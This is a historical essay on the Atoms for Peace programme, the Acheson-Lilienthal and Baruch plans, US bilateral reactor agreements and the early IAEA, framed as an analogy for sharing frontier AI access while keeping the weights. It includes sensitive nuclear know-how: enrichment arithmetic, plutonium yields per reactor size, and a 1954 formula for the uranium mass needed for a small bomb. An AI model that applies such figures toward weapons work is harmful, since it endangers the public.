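# Atoms for Peace: offering access to a powerful technology in exchange for safeguards, from reactors to frontier AI

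## Nuclear technology and the attempts to control it before 1953

Under Atoms for Peace, an American policy of the 1950s, the United States offered other countries nuclear reactors, fuel and training in return for promises to use them peacefully and admit inspectors. President Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed the policy at the United Nations in December 1953, and it led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957 and still inspects nuclear plants around the world. Most recipients used the technology only for medicine, research and electricity, but a few, including India, used what they had received in their efforts to build a bomb.

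Some writers on AI policy now propose sharing the most capable AI models on the same pattern. American companies already sell foreigners access to such models over a network while keeping the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone would need to copy it. In both cases the question is whether a leading power can prevent misuse and rival programmes by letting others use a technology while keeping control of its source. For nuclear technology, the answer depends a good deal on how people make the material for a bomb.

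### Two routes to bomb material

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, strikes another nucleus and splits it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Material that can sustain this reaction is called fissile. The two fissile materials that matter here are uranium-235, which occurs in nature only in dilute form, and plutonium, which hardly occurs in nature at all.

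Mined uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of an element that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. To separate the two isotopes, a plant has to exploit a weight difference of about one percent. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, pumped uranium gas thousands of times through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross very slightly faster. Later plants spin the gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons usually take about 90 percent.

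A country that enriches uranium to 4 percent for its power stations has already done most of the work of enriching it to 90 percent for a bomb. One kilogram of 90 percent uranium contains the uranium-235 from about 127 kilograms of natural uranium, if the plant wastes none. Enriching those 127 kilograms to 4 percent leaves about 22 kilograms, and enriching the 22 to 90 percent leaves one. The plant has therefore removed more than 100 of the 126 kilograms of unwanted uranium-238 by the time it has made reactor fuel.

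The other route uses a reactor, which keeps a chain reaction steady. Uranium-238 in the reactor absorbs some of the neutrons and turns into plutonium within days. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can dissolve the used fuel in acid and extract the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. The chemistry is fairly ordinary, but used fuel gives off enough radiation to kill an unshielded person, so operators have to work by remote control behind thick concrete. A reactor with very pure graphite or heavy water in its core can run on natural uranium, so a country can take this route without enriching uranium.

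Each of these steps also has civilian uses. A reactor that makes electricity or medical isotopes also makes plutonium, and the physicists who run it and the chemists who handle its fuel learn skills that a weapons programme needs. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer, gives an American example in *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (2019), his summary of the official history of the period. Around 1952, one idea for drawing private industry into nuclear power was to let utilities sell their plutonium to the government for weapons, but officials dropped it because the military reactors already made enough.

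### How much plutonium a reactor makes

Some reactors are more dangerous than others, and size matters a great deal. Engineers rate reactors by heat output, in megawatts. A reactor that runs at one megawatt for one day produces one megawatt-day of heat and, if its fuel is natural uranium, roughly one gram of plutonium. In planning its inspections, the IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon, including an allowance for losses in manufacture.

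A 40-megawatt reactor running all year makes 40 × 365 = 14,600 grams of plutonium, or 14.6 kilograms. That is enough for nearly two weapons at 8 kilograms each, with the first 8 kilograms ready after 200 days. A 1-megawatt reactor makes 365 grams a year and would need about 22 years to reach 8 kilograms. Real reactors stop for refuelling and repairs. If both run 70 percent of the time, the larger still makes about 10 kilograms a year, more than one weapon's worth, and the smaller needs 31 years to reach 8 kilograms.

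A 1-megawatt reactor is close to useless as a plutonium source, though it can train the people who will later run a bigger one. But many research reactors, the small ones built for experiments and training, ran on highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more). The higher the enrichment, the less uranium-238 the fuel contains and the less plutonium it yields, but if the enrichment is high enough, the fresh fuel is itself bomb material.

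Getting the material is also much harder than learning what to do with it. A group of American consultants judged in 1946 that giving a rival the theory might save it a year or so, or no significant time at all. Even with the theory, they thought, the rival would face a major programme "surely lasting many years". It would have to find uranium, build very large plants, and run them long enough to accumulate kilograms of the material.

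### International ownership

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, appeared in March 1946. A group of consultants wrote it to advise Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, on how to keep atomic energy out of weapons. David Lilienthal, head of a federal power company, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known member.

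The consultants first considered having nations renounce the bomb and submit to inspection, and they unanimously rejected the idea. Peaceful and military work were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", so an inspector would have to judge what the operators of a lawful plant intended. A single diffusion plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to track where scientists, and probably students, worked, and the consultants doubted that able people would want such a job. They worried more about rivalry, because a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first.

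They proposed instead to take the dangerous activities away from nations. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing uranium-235 or plutonium in quantity, and turning these into a weapon. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium-making reactors, reprocessing and research on explosives all counted as dangerous, and an international Atomic Development Authority would own and run them. Nations and private firms could do the rest under licence, including research with small reactors. The Authority would lease them the fuel but keep ownership of it.

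This design was attractive because it made detection simple. Any enrichment plant in national hands would be a violation from the day construction began, and nobody would need to prove a motive, whereas under a plain ban on weapons the plant would be legal and its purpose in doubt. The consultants also wanted the Authority to spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have the same facilities on theirs.

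The scheme relied partly on "denaturing", which means mixing the fuel with an isotope that makes it unsuitable for bombs but still usable in reactors. Twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project soon described the limits of this method in a statement that the U.S. Department of State released in April 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They said that a country could undo the mixing with a separation plant that would take one to three years to build, and that for some materials denaturing would only weaken the bomb. They still thought it would help as part of a wider system, though it would give no protection by itself.

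Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, presented the American version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, in a speech that Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority and the leased fuel but put much more weight on punishment. Violators would face fixed penalties, and none of the five great powers could use its Security Council veto to shield them. His reason was that once the Authority had plants in many countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system, penalties included, was working.

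The Soviet Union objected to that order. Five days later its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and destroying all of them within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, called the Baruch Plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. The accusation had some basis in the Americans' own text. Barnard and colleagues had assured their government that if the scheme collapsed at any point during the transition, the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons. Meanwhile, every other country would have opened its territory to foreign geologists. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

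Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), which draws on cables from Stalin's files, the historian David Holloway interprets the Soviet proposals as an effort to deny Washington a political gain. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, but this came after one of the delegation's scientific advisers had complained that Moscow appeared to oppose any verification. Holloway also quotes Gromyko's view, decades later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and did not expect Truman to give up his. This is one man's recollection, but the date of the crash programme supports it. On 31 December 1946 the UN commission endorsed the plan by ten votes, with the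 Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council, and OSTI, the technical information office of the U.S. Department of Energy, calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

### Secrecy

By then, the U.S. Congress had already passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material in the country and of nearly every plant that could make it. The Act barred the Commission from supplying fissile material to any foreign government. It also banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards were in place. The Baruch Plan was the only serious proposal for such safeguards, so its failure left the ban with no end in sight. Anyone who passed on restricted data in order to injure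 the United States could be executed.

The rule also applied to allies. British scientists had worked on the wartime project, and Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue the collaboration after the war. The Act largely ended it. The British government decided in January 1947 to develop its own bomb, built reactors to make the plutonium, and tested a weapon off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952.

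The Soviet Union had already tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. Two of the American project's scientific leaders, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had expected a lead of no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Espionage helped the Soviet effort. In 1945, before the Act existed, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet device was a close copy. Yet Soviet engineers did not start their first plutonium-producing reactor until June 1948. They had the design for three years before they could begin to make the plutonium, roughly as Barnard and colleagues would have predicted.

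The Soviet Union had help from spies and Britain from its own veterans of the Manhattan Project, so the two tests do not prove that secrecy was useless against smaller countries with neither. They did remove the reason for applying secrecy so broadly. The United States was keeping reactor technology from friends while its main adversary already had the bomb, and it had little left to withhold from Britain that might have influenced British choices. Congress relaxed the restrictions somewhat in *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed the Commission to share data on reactors and even on the production of fissile material with another nation. Sharing required a unanimous Commission, a written finding by the President and thirty days' notice to a congressional committee. The law still barred sharing weapon designs.

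### Access without ownership

A third policy, between refusing everyone and handing the industry to an international body, was access without ownership, in which the recipient may use a technology while the supplier keeps the means of producing it. Its elements were familiar by 1953. Barnard and colleagues had proposed leasing fuel, and the 1946 Act let the Commission distribute fissile material to American laboratories and hospitals, in amounts too small for a bomb, while keeping title and the power to recall it from anyone who misused it. Extending such terms to foreign governments would not require Soviet consent, because the United States would own the material.

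It also gave up the best feature of the 1946 plan. Without the Authority, a national enrichment plant or plutonium reactor would break no rule. The supplier could attach conditions to what it supplied, but could only hope that recipients would find building their own plants too expensive or not worth the trouble.

How much control the supplier keeps depends on what it hands over, and there are four things to tell apart:

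- Use: isotopes from the supplier's reactor, or time on its machines. The supplier can stop this at once.
- Equipment: a reactor on the recipient's soil, with the fuel inside it. The supplier can hold back spare parts and the next load of fuel, but it needs the recipient's cooperation to retrieve what it has already delivered.
- The means of production: enrichment plants, reprocessing plants, and reactors large enough to make plutonium by the kilogram. A recipient that has these, and uranium, can carry on without the supplier.
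- Knowledge: training, designs, operating experience. No supplier can take it back, and some of it travels with the other three, because people who run a reactor learn how reactors work.

In practice the categories overlap. A 1-megawatt research reactor is equipment, but a 40-megawatt natural-uranium reactor, which may be supplied under the same contract and for the same stated purpose, makes enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year.

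## The offer of 1953 and the agreements that carried it out

At the United Nations on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed a shared pool of nuclear material, not a supply of American reactors. According to the Eisenhower Library's text, *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953), the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, would start giving uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for farming, medicine and especially electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world".

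Most of the speech was about weapons. Eisenhower said that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions and that its monopoly had ended several years before. He expected the knowledge held by a few nations to spread to others, "possibly all others". He offered the pool as a first step that needed little trust. Countries could begin with small contributions and without first agreeing on worldwide inspection, which had been one of the sticking points of the Baruch Plan.

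The speech grew out of Operation Candor, a White House plan from earlier in 1953 to tell the American public how destructive the new weapons were. Eisenhower told the Assembly that he had first meant these thoughts mainly for Americans. He suggested the pool himself in September. Robert Cutler, his national security adviser, passed the idea to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and added that the two powers could set the contribution at a figure the United States could spare but the Soviet Union would find hard to match. The United States had the larger stockpile, so equal contributions would have taken a larger share of the Soviet one. Even so, the pool would have been only a mild form of disarmament, because both sides could have kept running their enrichment plants and plutonium reactors and replaced what they gave.

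The Soviet Union did not accept the disarmament part of the offer, according to a progress report by the State Department and AEC (1957) to the National Security Council, the President's committee of senior officials for foreign and defence policy. Talks about the agency went on until a conference approved its statute in October 1956. In 1954, without waiting for the talks to end, the Council recommended that the United States set aside some uranium "of less than weapon quality" and help selected countries build small reactors under bilateral agreements, but not pay for the construction.

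Under the 1953 plan, both blocs would have given up nuclear material and an international body would have decided who received it. Under the bilateral programme, the United States gave up nothing it needed from its weapons stockpile, chose the recipients and set the conditions. It also left out the Soviet Union, which the speech had called indispensable. When Eisenhower released a large amount of uranium for sale or lease in 1956, he excluded the Soviet Union and its satellites, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Forbids Uranium Sales to Soviet Union* (1956).

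### What Washington wanted from it

The Council set out its aims in March 1955 in policy paper NSC 5507/2. It wanted to keep American leadership in the peaceful uses of atomic energy, particularly atomic power, and to speed their development in friendly countries. It also wanted to strengthen the cohesion of the "free world", keep the Soviet Union from exploiting the subject, secure American access to uranium and other raw materials, and prevent anyone from diverting fissile material to weapons.

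Eisenhower had presented the programme as a route to arms control, and some officials still hoped in 1957 that it would become one. They pointed out that the Soviet Union had cooperated on a scientific conference and voted for the agency's statute, and they thought that habits of cooperation might lead to agreement on weapons, but they admitted that the hopes of 1953 remained unfulfilled. Eisenhower himself had told the Council in February 1955 that he would once have traded away all nuclear weapons under a foolproof system, but that he no longer believed anyone could devise one.

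That remark comes from the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), which also contains good evidence for the view that the programme was propaganda. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, reported that the speech had transformed attitudes there towards the United States, and that an American exhibition on atomic energy had been almost as electrifying. He wanted to use atomic energy to attract young leaders from around the world. Two years later, the State Department and AEC argued that sharing its benefits had made the American position more acceptable abroad during intense campaigning against nuclear tests. They called the gain substantial but conceded that nobody could measure it.

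At the same meeting John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, explained why the publicity had created a need for real reactors as well as exhibitions. The United States had spent more than a year promising a great boon to humanity. If the promise turned out to be "a dud and a bluff", he said, the country would be in a very serious position, and he dreaded what would happen if the Soviet Union got ahead. Cutler warned that it would be "a cruel deception" to promise cheap atomic power to countries that lacked the technology to use it. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, wanted to put off building power plants abroad. Eisenhower overruled the doubters. He thought reactors might already be economic in the Andes, and noted that people in Paris were paying $62 a ton for coal.

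The historian Mara Drogan has argued that Atoms for Peace was mainly foreign and economic policy, and much of the record supports her on foreign policy. Eisenhower wanted to move quickly with Turkey because the Turks were strong allies who needed power. The State Department and AEC wrote of regional programmes that would tie uncommitted Asian countries to those closer to the United States and help unify western Europe. The economic motive was real too, but in the 1950s it rested mostly on expected sales. By early 1957, about a dozen American companies were offering reactors for export and had sold sixteen, all small research reactors. No foreign buyer had yet asked the Export-Import Bank, the government's export lender, for a loan towards a power reactor.

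These readings can all be true at once. The mixture of aims affected control because preventing diversion was one of six, and most of the others called for signing agreements quickly.

### The Act of 1954 and the 20 percent limit

Until 1954, a law Congress had passed in 1946 prevented the United States from carrying out the offer. Eisenhower signed its replacement, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, on 30 August. The new act let private companies own reactors under licence, and it let the Atomic Energy Commission supply other countries if their governments first concluded an agreement for cooperation. The foreign government had to guarantee that it would maintain safeguards, that it would not use what it received for weapons or any other military purpose, and that it would not pass anything on without permission. The President had to find in writing that the agreement would not put American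 security at unreasonable risk. The agreement then had to be before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for thirty days before it could take effect.

The Act also preserved the government's monopoly on distributing enriched uranium, so an American company could sell a reactor to a foreign customer but not the enriched uranium to run it.

The Council had ruled out fuel of weapons quality without defining the term, and nobody in the government had yet done so. Commission staff worked out a definition in a 1954 draft, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*. They estimated that uranium below about 5 percent uranium-235 cannot support an explosion in any quantity. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory considered 10 percent uranium unsuitable for any practical weapon. Above that, the amount matters. For a small bomb with the force of a thousand tons of TNT,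 the staff used an approximate formula:

kilograms of uranium needed = 2 ÷ C^1.7

C is the fraction of uranium-235. For nearly pure uranium-235, C is close to 1 and the formula gives about 2 kilograms. For uranium enriched to 20 percent, 0.2^1.7 is about 0.065, and 2 ÷ 0.065 gives 31 kilograms. The staff added that making a bomb from those 31 kilograms "would require the utmost ingenuity". They recommended that the United States supply uranium enriched up to 20 percent, and that no country hold more of it than the formula allowed.

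The limit put the recipients at little disadvantage. American research reactors commonly ran on uranium enriched to 93 percent, and the staff calculated that a similar reactor on 20 percent fuel would need only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235. At 10 percent it might need two or three times as much, and the reactor would cost noticeably more. However, no American reactor had yet run on fuel between 10 and 20 percent. The fuel plates would have to hold far more uranium in the same space, and manufacturers had limited experience with the materials that could do this.

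Lower enrichment also meant more plutonium. In the staff's comparison, a 30-megawatt reactor would make less than 0.02 grams of plutonium a day on 93 percent fuel and about 0.6 grams on 20 percent fuel. At the higher rate, even a reactor that never stopped would need more than 36 years to make the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. A natural-uranium reactor of the same power would make about fifty times as much plutonium as one on 20 percent fuel. For a supplier worried about weapons, the 20 percent reactor was a good compromise, since neither its fresh fuel nor its used fuel offered an easy route to a bomb.

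### What an early agreement gave and kept

On 3 May 1955, Eisenhower announced the first agreement for cooperation under the new Act, with Turkey (*Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey*, 1955). The Commission would lease Turkey up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235 from an initial 100 kilograms that Eisenhower had approved for research abroad. The two countries signed the agreement on 10 June (State Department, *Atomic energy cooperation for civil uses*, 1955).

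Sixteen more countries signed between 15 June and 11 August 1955, three of them on the same day, according to the contents lists of the United Nations' *Treaty Series, Volume 235* (1956) and *Treaty Series, Volume 239* (1956). Israel signed on 12 July, and its agreement, in the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955), is short enough to go through in full.

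Israel would own its reactor. Article IV allowed the Israeli government, or companies it authorised, to buy equipment and services directly from American firms. Article III let the Commission sell or lease reactor materials, other than fissile material, that were not on the open market. Israel promised to use what it bought only for research reactors and related research, unless the two sides agreed otherwise. Article VII contained the three guarantees that the Act required.

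The fuel was on loan, and Article II limited it to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent. At 20 percent, that is 30 kilograms of uranium, one less than the 31 that the Commission's formula gave for a small bomb. Neither document connects the two figures, but their closeness is probably deliberate.

The Commission could exceed the cap by supplying more fuel to keep the reactor running while used elements cooled in Israel or travelled back to the United States. The State Department and AEC assumed in their planning that such "pipeline" clauses tripled the amounts stated in the agreements. On that assumption, a country with a 6-kilogram cap could account for 90 kilograms of uranium at a time, some of it in transit and some too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding.

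Israel had to send back worn-out fuel elements and could not change their form or content beforehand unless the Commission agreed. This ruled out reprocessing, so any plutonium in the used fuel would return to America with the uranium.

Under Article I, the two governments would exchange information on how to design, build and run research reactors, on health and safety, and on the uses of isotopes. Israel would keep whatever it learned from these exchanges. Article V excluded Restricted Data, information that the Act kept secret.

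The United States therefore kept ownership of the fuel, the enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the secret data. Israel had to record the reactor's power level and the burn-up of its fuel (how much of the uranium-235 the reactor had consumed) and report both every year. An outsider can use these records to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made. Israel also had to let the Commission's representatives observe the leased fuel and the reactor on request. The agreement ran for five years and could be renewed. When it ended, Israel had to deliver all the leased fuel to a site in the United States at its own expense.

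There were several gaps:

- Israel itself was responsible for the safeguards. The Commission could visit "from time to time", but it had no inspectors stationed there and no schedule.
- The duty to keep records applied only to reactors built under the agreement. France later supplied Israel with a much larger reactor, at Dimona, which these terms did not touch.
- No clause set a penalty. If Israel broke a promise, the Commission could refuse the next load of fuel or ask for the last one back.
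- The fuel had to go home at the end, but the text has no equivalent clause for the reactor, and it does not specify whether the ban on military use would outlast the agreement.

Nothing in the agreement stopped Israel from building an enrichment plant or a plutonium reactor with its own or a third country's materials.

Power reactors needed more fuel and different terms. In November 1956 Eisenhower approved a charge of about $16 for each gram of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent, down from $25. The United States also offered to pay $12 a gram for the plutonium its fuel produced, which it promised to use only for peaceful purposes. At that price, the 8 kilograms needed for a bomb would earn the seller $96,000, which might persuade an electricity company to sell its plutonium but would hardly influence a government that wanted a weapon.

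### Grants, training and the conference at Geneva

The Council's original plan included no American money for construction. Eisenhower changed this on 11 June 1955, when he offered to pay half the cost of research reactors in friendly countries, up to $350,000 each. The Commission estimated that a small reactor of the simplest type cost about $300,000 and a 1-megawatt "swimming pool" reactor, whose core sits in an open tank of water, about $500,000, excluding the building and fuel. The grant made a reactor affordable for governments that had little other nuclear activity, and for some of them it may have been as much a symbol as a research tool.

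The reactors needed trained staff. In March 1955 the Commission opened a school for reactor science and engineering at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, and ran it with two American universities. By February 1957 the school had graduated 162 students, 116 of them from 34 foreign countries. Another course, at Oak Ridge, taught scientists to use radioactive isotopes in medicine, farming and research. The Commission also gave foreign governments technical libraries, which Strauss described to the Council as 200 linear feet of books. By early 1957 foreigners had made 1,224 unclassified visits to the Commission's installations.

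The International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy, held in Geneva in August 1955, was the largest scientific meeting up to then. The United States had proposed it and contributed a huge amount of material, much of it newly declassified, and Soviet scientists took part. The State Department and AEC ranked it as the programme's greatest concrete achievement so far. The published papers covered, among other subjects, the solvent chemistry used to separate plutonium from used fuel. Washington kept control of reprocessing plants in its agreements while scientists, including American ones, described how such plants worked.

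The release of information continued after Geneva. In December 1956 the United States, Britain and Canada announced a revised declassification guide, which opened up everything essential to designing, building and running a civilian power reactor. This sped up negotiations by removing the need for security arrangements with each new partner. It also narrowed the category of secret data that Article V of Israel's agreement protected.

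It is hard to judge how much this mattered. Some of the knowledge would have spread anyway, as Eisenhower had said in 1953, and British and French scientists had worked out much of it on their own. But for a country without experienced nuclear scientists, a working reactor, trained staff and a library together probably saved years.

### What the programme had delivered by 1957

By February 1957 the United States had negotiated 43 agreements. The State Department and AEC listed 33 countries with agreements on research reactors and eight with agreements on power reactors. The Netherlands and Switzerland appear on both lists, so the total is 39 countries, the same number that American officials cited when the conference on the IAEA's statute met in 1956. Not all the agreements had taken effect by July 1957, when 29 research agreements and seven power agreements were in force, according to the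 American Presidency Project's *Statement by the President Announcing Determination Making Additional Uranium 235 Available*.

The amount of uranium on offer grew quickly. On 22 February 1956 Eisenhower set aside 40,000 kilograms of uranium-235, half for use at home and half for use abroad. (The State Department and AEC gave the date as February 1955, but Eisenhower's later statement shows this is an error.) In October 1956 he promised the future IAEA 5,000 of the 20,000 kilograms for foreign use. In July 1957 he raised the total to 100,000 kilograms, again split equally, and put its value at about $1.7 billion.

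Research reactors accounted for very little of this. If all 33 countries had Israel's cap of 6 kilograms, and the pipeline clauses tripled it, together they would have needed about 600 kilograms. The rest was for power stations that hardly anyone had begun to build. The six western European countries forming Euratom planned to have 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by 1967. Thomas Murray, one of the Commission's five members, was less optimistic. He expected that in 1960 only one American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, would be producing atomic electricity in quantity, and he wanted the government to build large reactors itself.

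The United States signed agreements faster than it put controls in place. Twelve countries had ordered sixteen research reactors from six American manufacturers, but the United States had not yet shipped a sizeable quantity of enriched uranium to any one country or carried out any inspections, so nobody knew how the safeguards would work in practice. Officials had also noticed a flaw in their policy, NSC 5507/2. It was meant to prevent the diversion of material that the United States supplied, but they now thought that the plutonium made in a supplied reactor was "an equally if not more important" problem.

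They also had doubts about whether American supply would discourage independent programmes. India and, to a lesser degree, Japan did not want to depend on the United States. Both countries and some others seemed to be planning their own sources of nuclear material, outside anyone's control. France and Germany showed a similar interest, though they also wanted American enriched fuel. India appeared determined to avoid safeguards altogether. Small countries with few scientists accepted the American terms readily, but the countries most able to build a bomb needed them least.

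Inspection eventually began, and the United States later handed much of it to the IAEA. The handover in Turkey took place on 5 June 1969, fourteen years after the first agreement, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement*.

### Highly enriched fuel and the effort to get it back

The 20 percent limit did not last. By early 1957 the Commission allowed two exceptions: gram quantities for particular experiments, and limited amounts for materials testing reactors, which bombard samples with neutrons to see how they withstand radiation. Users of such reactors want as many neutrons as possible from a small core, and highly enriched fuel provides them and lasts longer. Over the following years the Commission amended its agreements and supplied fuel enriched to around 90 percent to ordinary research reactors too.

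This undid the compromise of 1954, because a thief or a government could extract bomb material from the fresh fuel with simple chemistry. Even Turkey, the first partner, received highly enriched fuel. In 2005 the American embassy in Ankara worried that delays in ratifying a new agreement might hold up the fuel's return, according to a leaked cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

The United States also gave up some of its control over the fuel it supplied. After Congress changed the law in 1964, the United States sold foreign operators much of the fuel that it would previously have leased to them, and so lost an owner's right to recall it. It still accepted used fuel until the end of 1988, when it stopped taking back the highly enriched kind, partly because of domestic disputes over storage. For some years, foreign operators who wanted to return this bomb material to the United States could not.

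India's nuclear test in 1974 made Washington more cautious. In 1978 the Department of Energy began a programme, based at Argonne, to develop fuel below 20 percent enrichment for research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium. Its engineers packed more uranium into each fuel plate, as the Commission's staff had sketched in 1954. In 1992 Congress allowed further exports of highly enriched uranium only to reactors that could not yet use the new fuel and whose operators had agreed to convert when they could. In 1996 the United States began accepting used fuel again.

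Recovery has been slow and incomplete. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that the United States had sent about 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium abroad. The return programme covered only about 5,200 kilograms, and he expected it to recover about half of that. Much of the other 12,300 kilograms, which the programme did not cover, was in western Europe. The department later widened its efforts, and by the early 2020s its nuclear security agency reported that it had removed from foreign sites, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. That total includes Soviet-supplied uranium and material that operators diluted on the spot, so subtracting it from the 17,500 kilograms would not show how much American uranium is still abroad.

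## The IAEA: the fuel pool that faded and the inspections that grew

While American companies sold research reactors under bilateral agreements, diplomats were still negotiating the agency Eisenhower proposed in 1953. He wanted it to hold uranium from both sides of the Cold War and share it out. The agency opened in 1957, received almost no uranium, and spent its first years arguing about whether it should have inspectors. Inspection later became the main reason governments cared about the agency.

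### From the speech to the statute

The Soviet Union's first replies were dismissive. Washington gave the Soviet ambassador an outline of the agency in March 1954, and Moscow answered that the powers should first renounce nuclear weapons. Molotov also raised a technical objection, telling Dulles that the plan would spread stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world. Dulles was doubtful, and Gerard Smith, an American official, had to explain that Molotov knew the subject better than he did. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop the spread, Smith recalled, the best reply available was that "ways could be found".

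David Fischer tells this story in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). He helped negotiate the agency's statute and then worked there until 1981. The agency published the book for its fortieth anniversary, but Fischer is frank about the agency's failures.

In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would go ahead with or without it. Without Soviet uranium there was little point in an international body holding American uranium, and by November Lodge had suggested that the agency act as a clearing house for requests and leave the material where it was. Eight Western countries began drafting a statute in early 1955. Five had seats because they produced uranium, which still looked scarce. In July Moscow agreed to join the talks and offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India entered the drafting group in February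 1956, and the Americans revived the idea of a pool.

The hardest arguments were about inspection. The American draft gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" connected with the material under agreement. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear programme, thought this went much too far. He opposed inspection of natural uranium because countries with their own deposits would escape it. He also opposed a rule that inspections would follow the material from one generation to the next, such as from uranium to the plutonium made from it. He argued that a country that once asked the agency for help would never be free of inspectors. Another clause let the agency demand custody of any plutonium that a country did not need for its reactors, and Bhabha objected to giving such power to "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the agency's governing board.

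The statute also tied inspection to assistance. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, expected in *Atoms for Peace* that the countries already producing fissile material in quantity would not apply for assistance in the foreseeable future. In practice, then, inspectors would visit countries without weapons and not the nuclear powers. Several developing countries likened this to neo-colonialism. They were right about whom the rules covered, though a supplier could reply that there was little point in checking the United States for secret bomb-making when it already made bombs openly.

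India won a phrase limiting the agency's powers to those "relevant to the project or arrangement", and France and Switzerland found a compromise on plutonium. Thailand proposed, probably at American prompting, that countries could also ask for inspection of their own activities. Some delegates thought this naive, since no sensible government would ask to be inspected. The conference adopted the proposal anyway, and it later became a legal basis for inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

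The conference approved the statute unanimously on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. It made the agency responsible for promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy and for ensuring, as far as it could, that its help did not further any military purpose. Joining only required a country to pay its share of the costs, and a member that took nothing from the agency did not have to admit an inspector.

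### Why the pool stayed empty

The United States promised the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and offered to match whatever others gave before July 1960. The Soviet Union promised 50 kilograms and Britain 20. The agency now counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as enough for one weapon. By that measure the American pledge equalled about 200 weapons and the Soviet pledge two, though the Soviet uranium was to be below 20 percent enrichment. Eisenhower had hoped that contributions would draw down the American and Soviet stockpiles, but these were too small and too lopsided to do that.

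Other countries, including Canada and India, offered natural uranium. Only tiny quantities of the promised material ever reached Vienna, where the agency had its headquarters, and the agency did not build a store or hire guards.

In *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1960), Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, forwarded the official American explanation to the council. According to this explanation, uranium ore had been scarce in 1953 but was now in surplus, and nuclear power stations, the expected customers, were arriving more slowly than planned. The IAEA made a similar point about uranium in an early issue of its bulletin, but added that individual countries might still lack their own supply.

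For these reasons, no country was desperate for the agency's uranium, but some did want enriched fuel, and they got it from Washington. According to the progress report that Lay forwarded, the United States supplied 486 kilograms of uranium-235 under bilateral agreements before July 1959 and another 339 kilograms in the next fifteen and a half months. The agency could have supplied that total of 825 kilograms six times over from the American pledge alone.

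Bilateral supply was easier for everyone. The buyer dealt directly with the manufacturer, paid no more and waited less. The United States could add a grant towards the reactor, while the IAEA's statute barred it from taking financial responsibility for a project. Many members of Congress wanted to choose the recipients themselves, and feared that an international body would send American uranium to Soviet allies. The Soviet Union asked its own customers only for a promise of peaceful use and the return of used fuel. It sent no inspectors, so a country that disliked inspection could buy from it instead.

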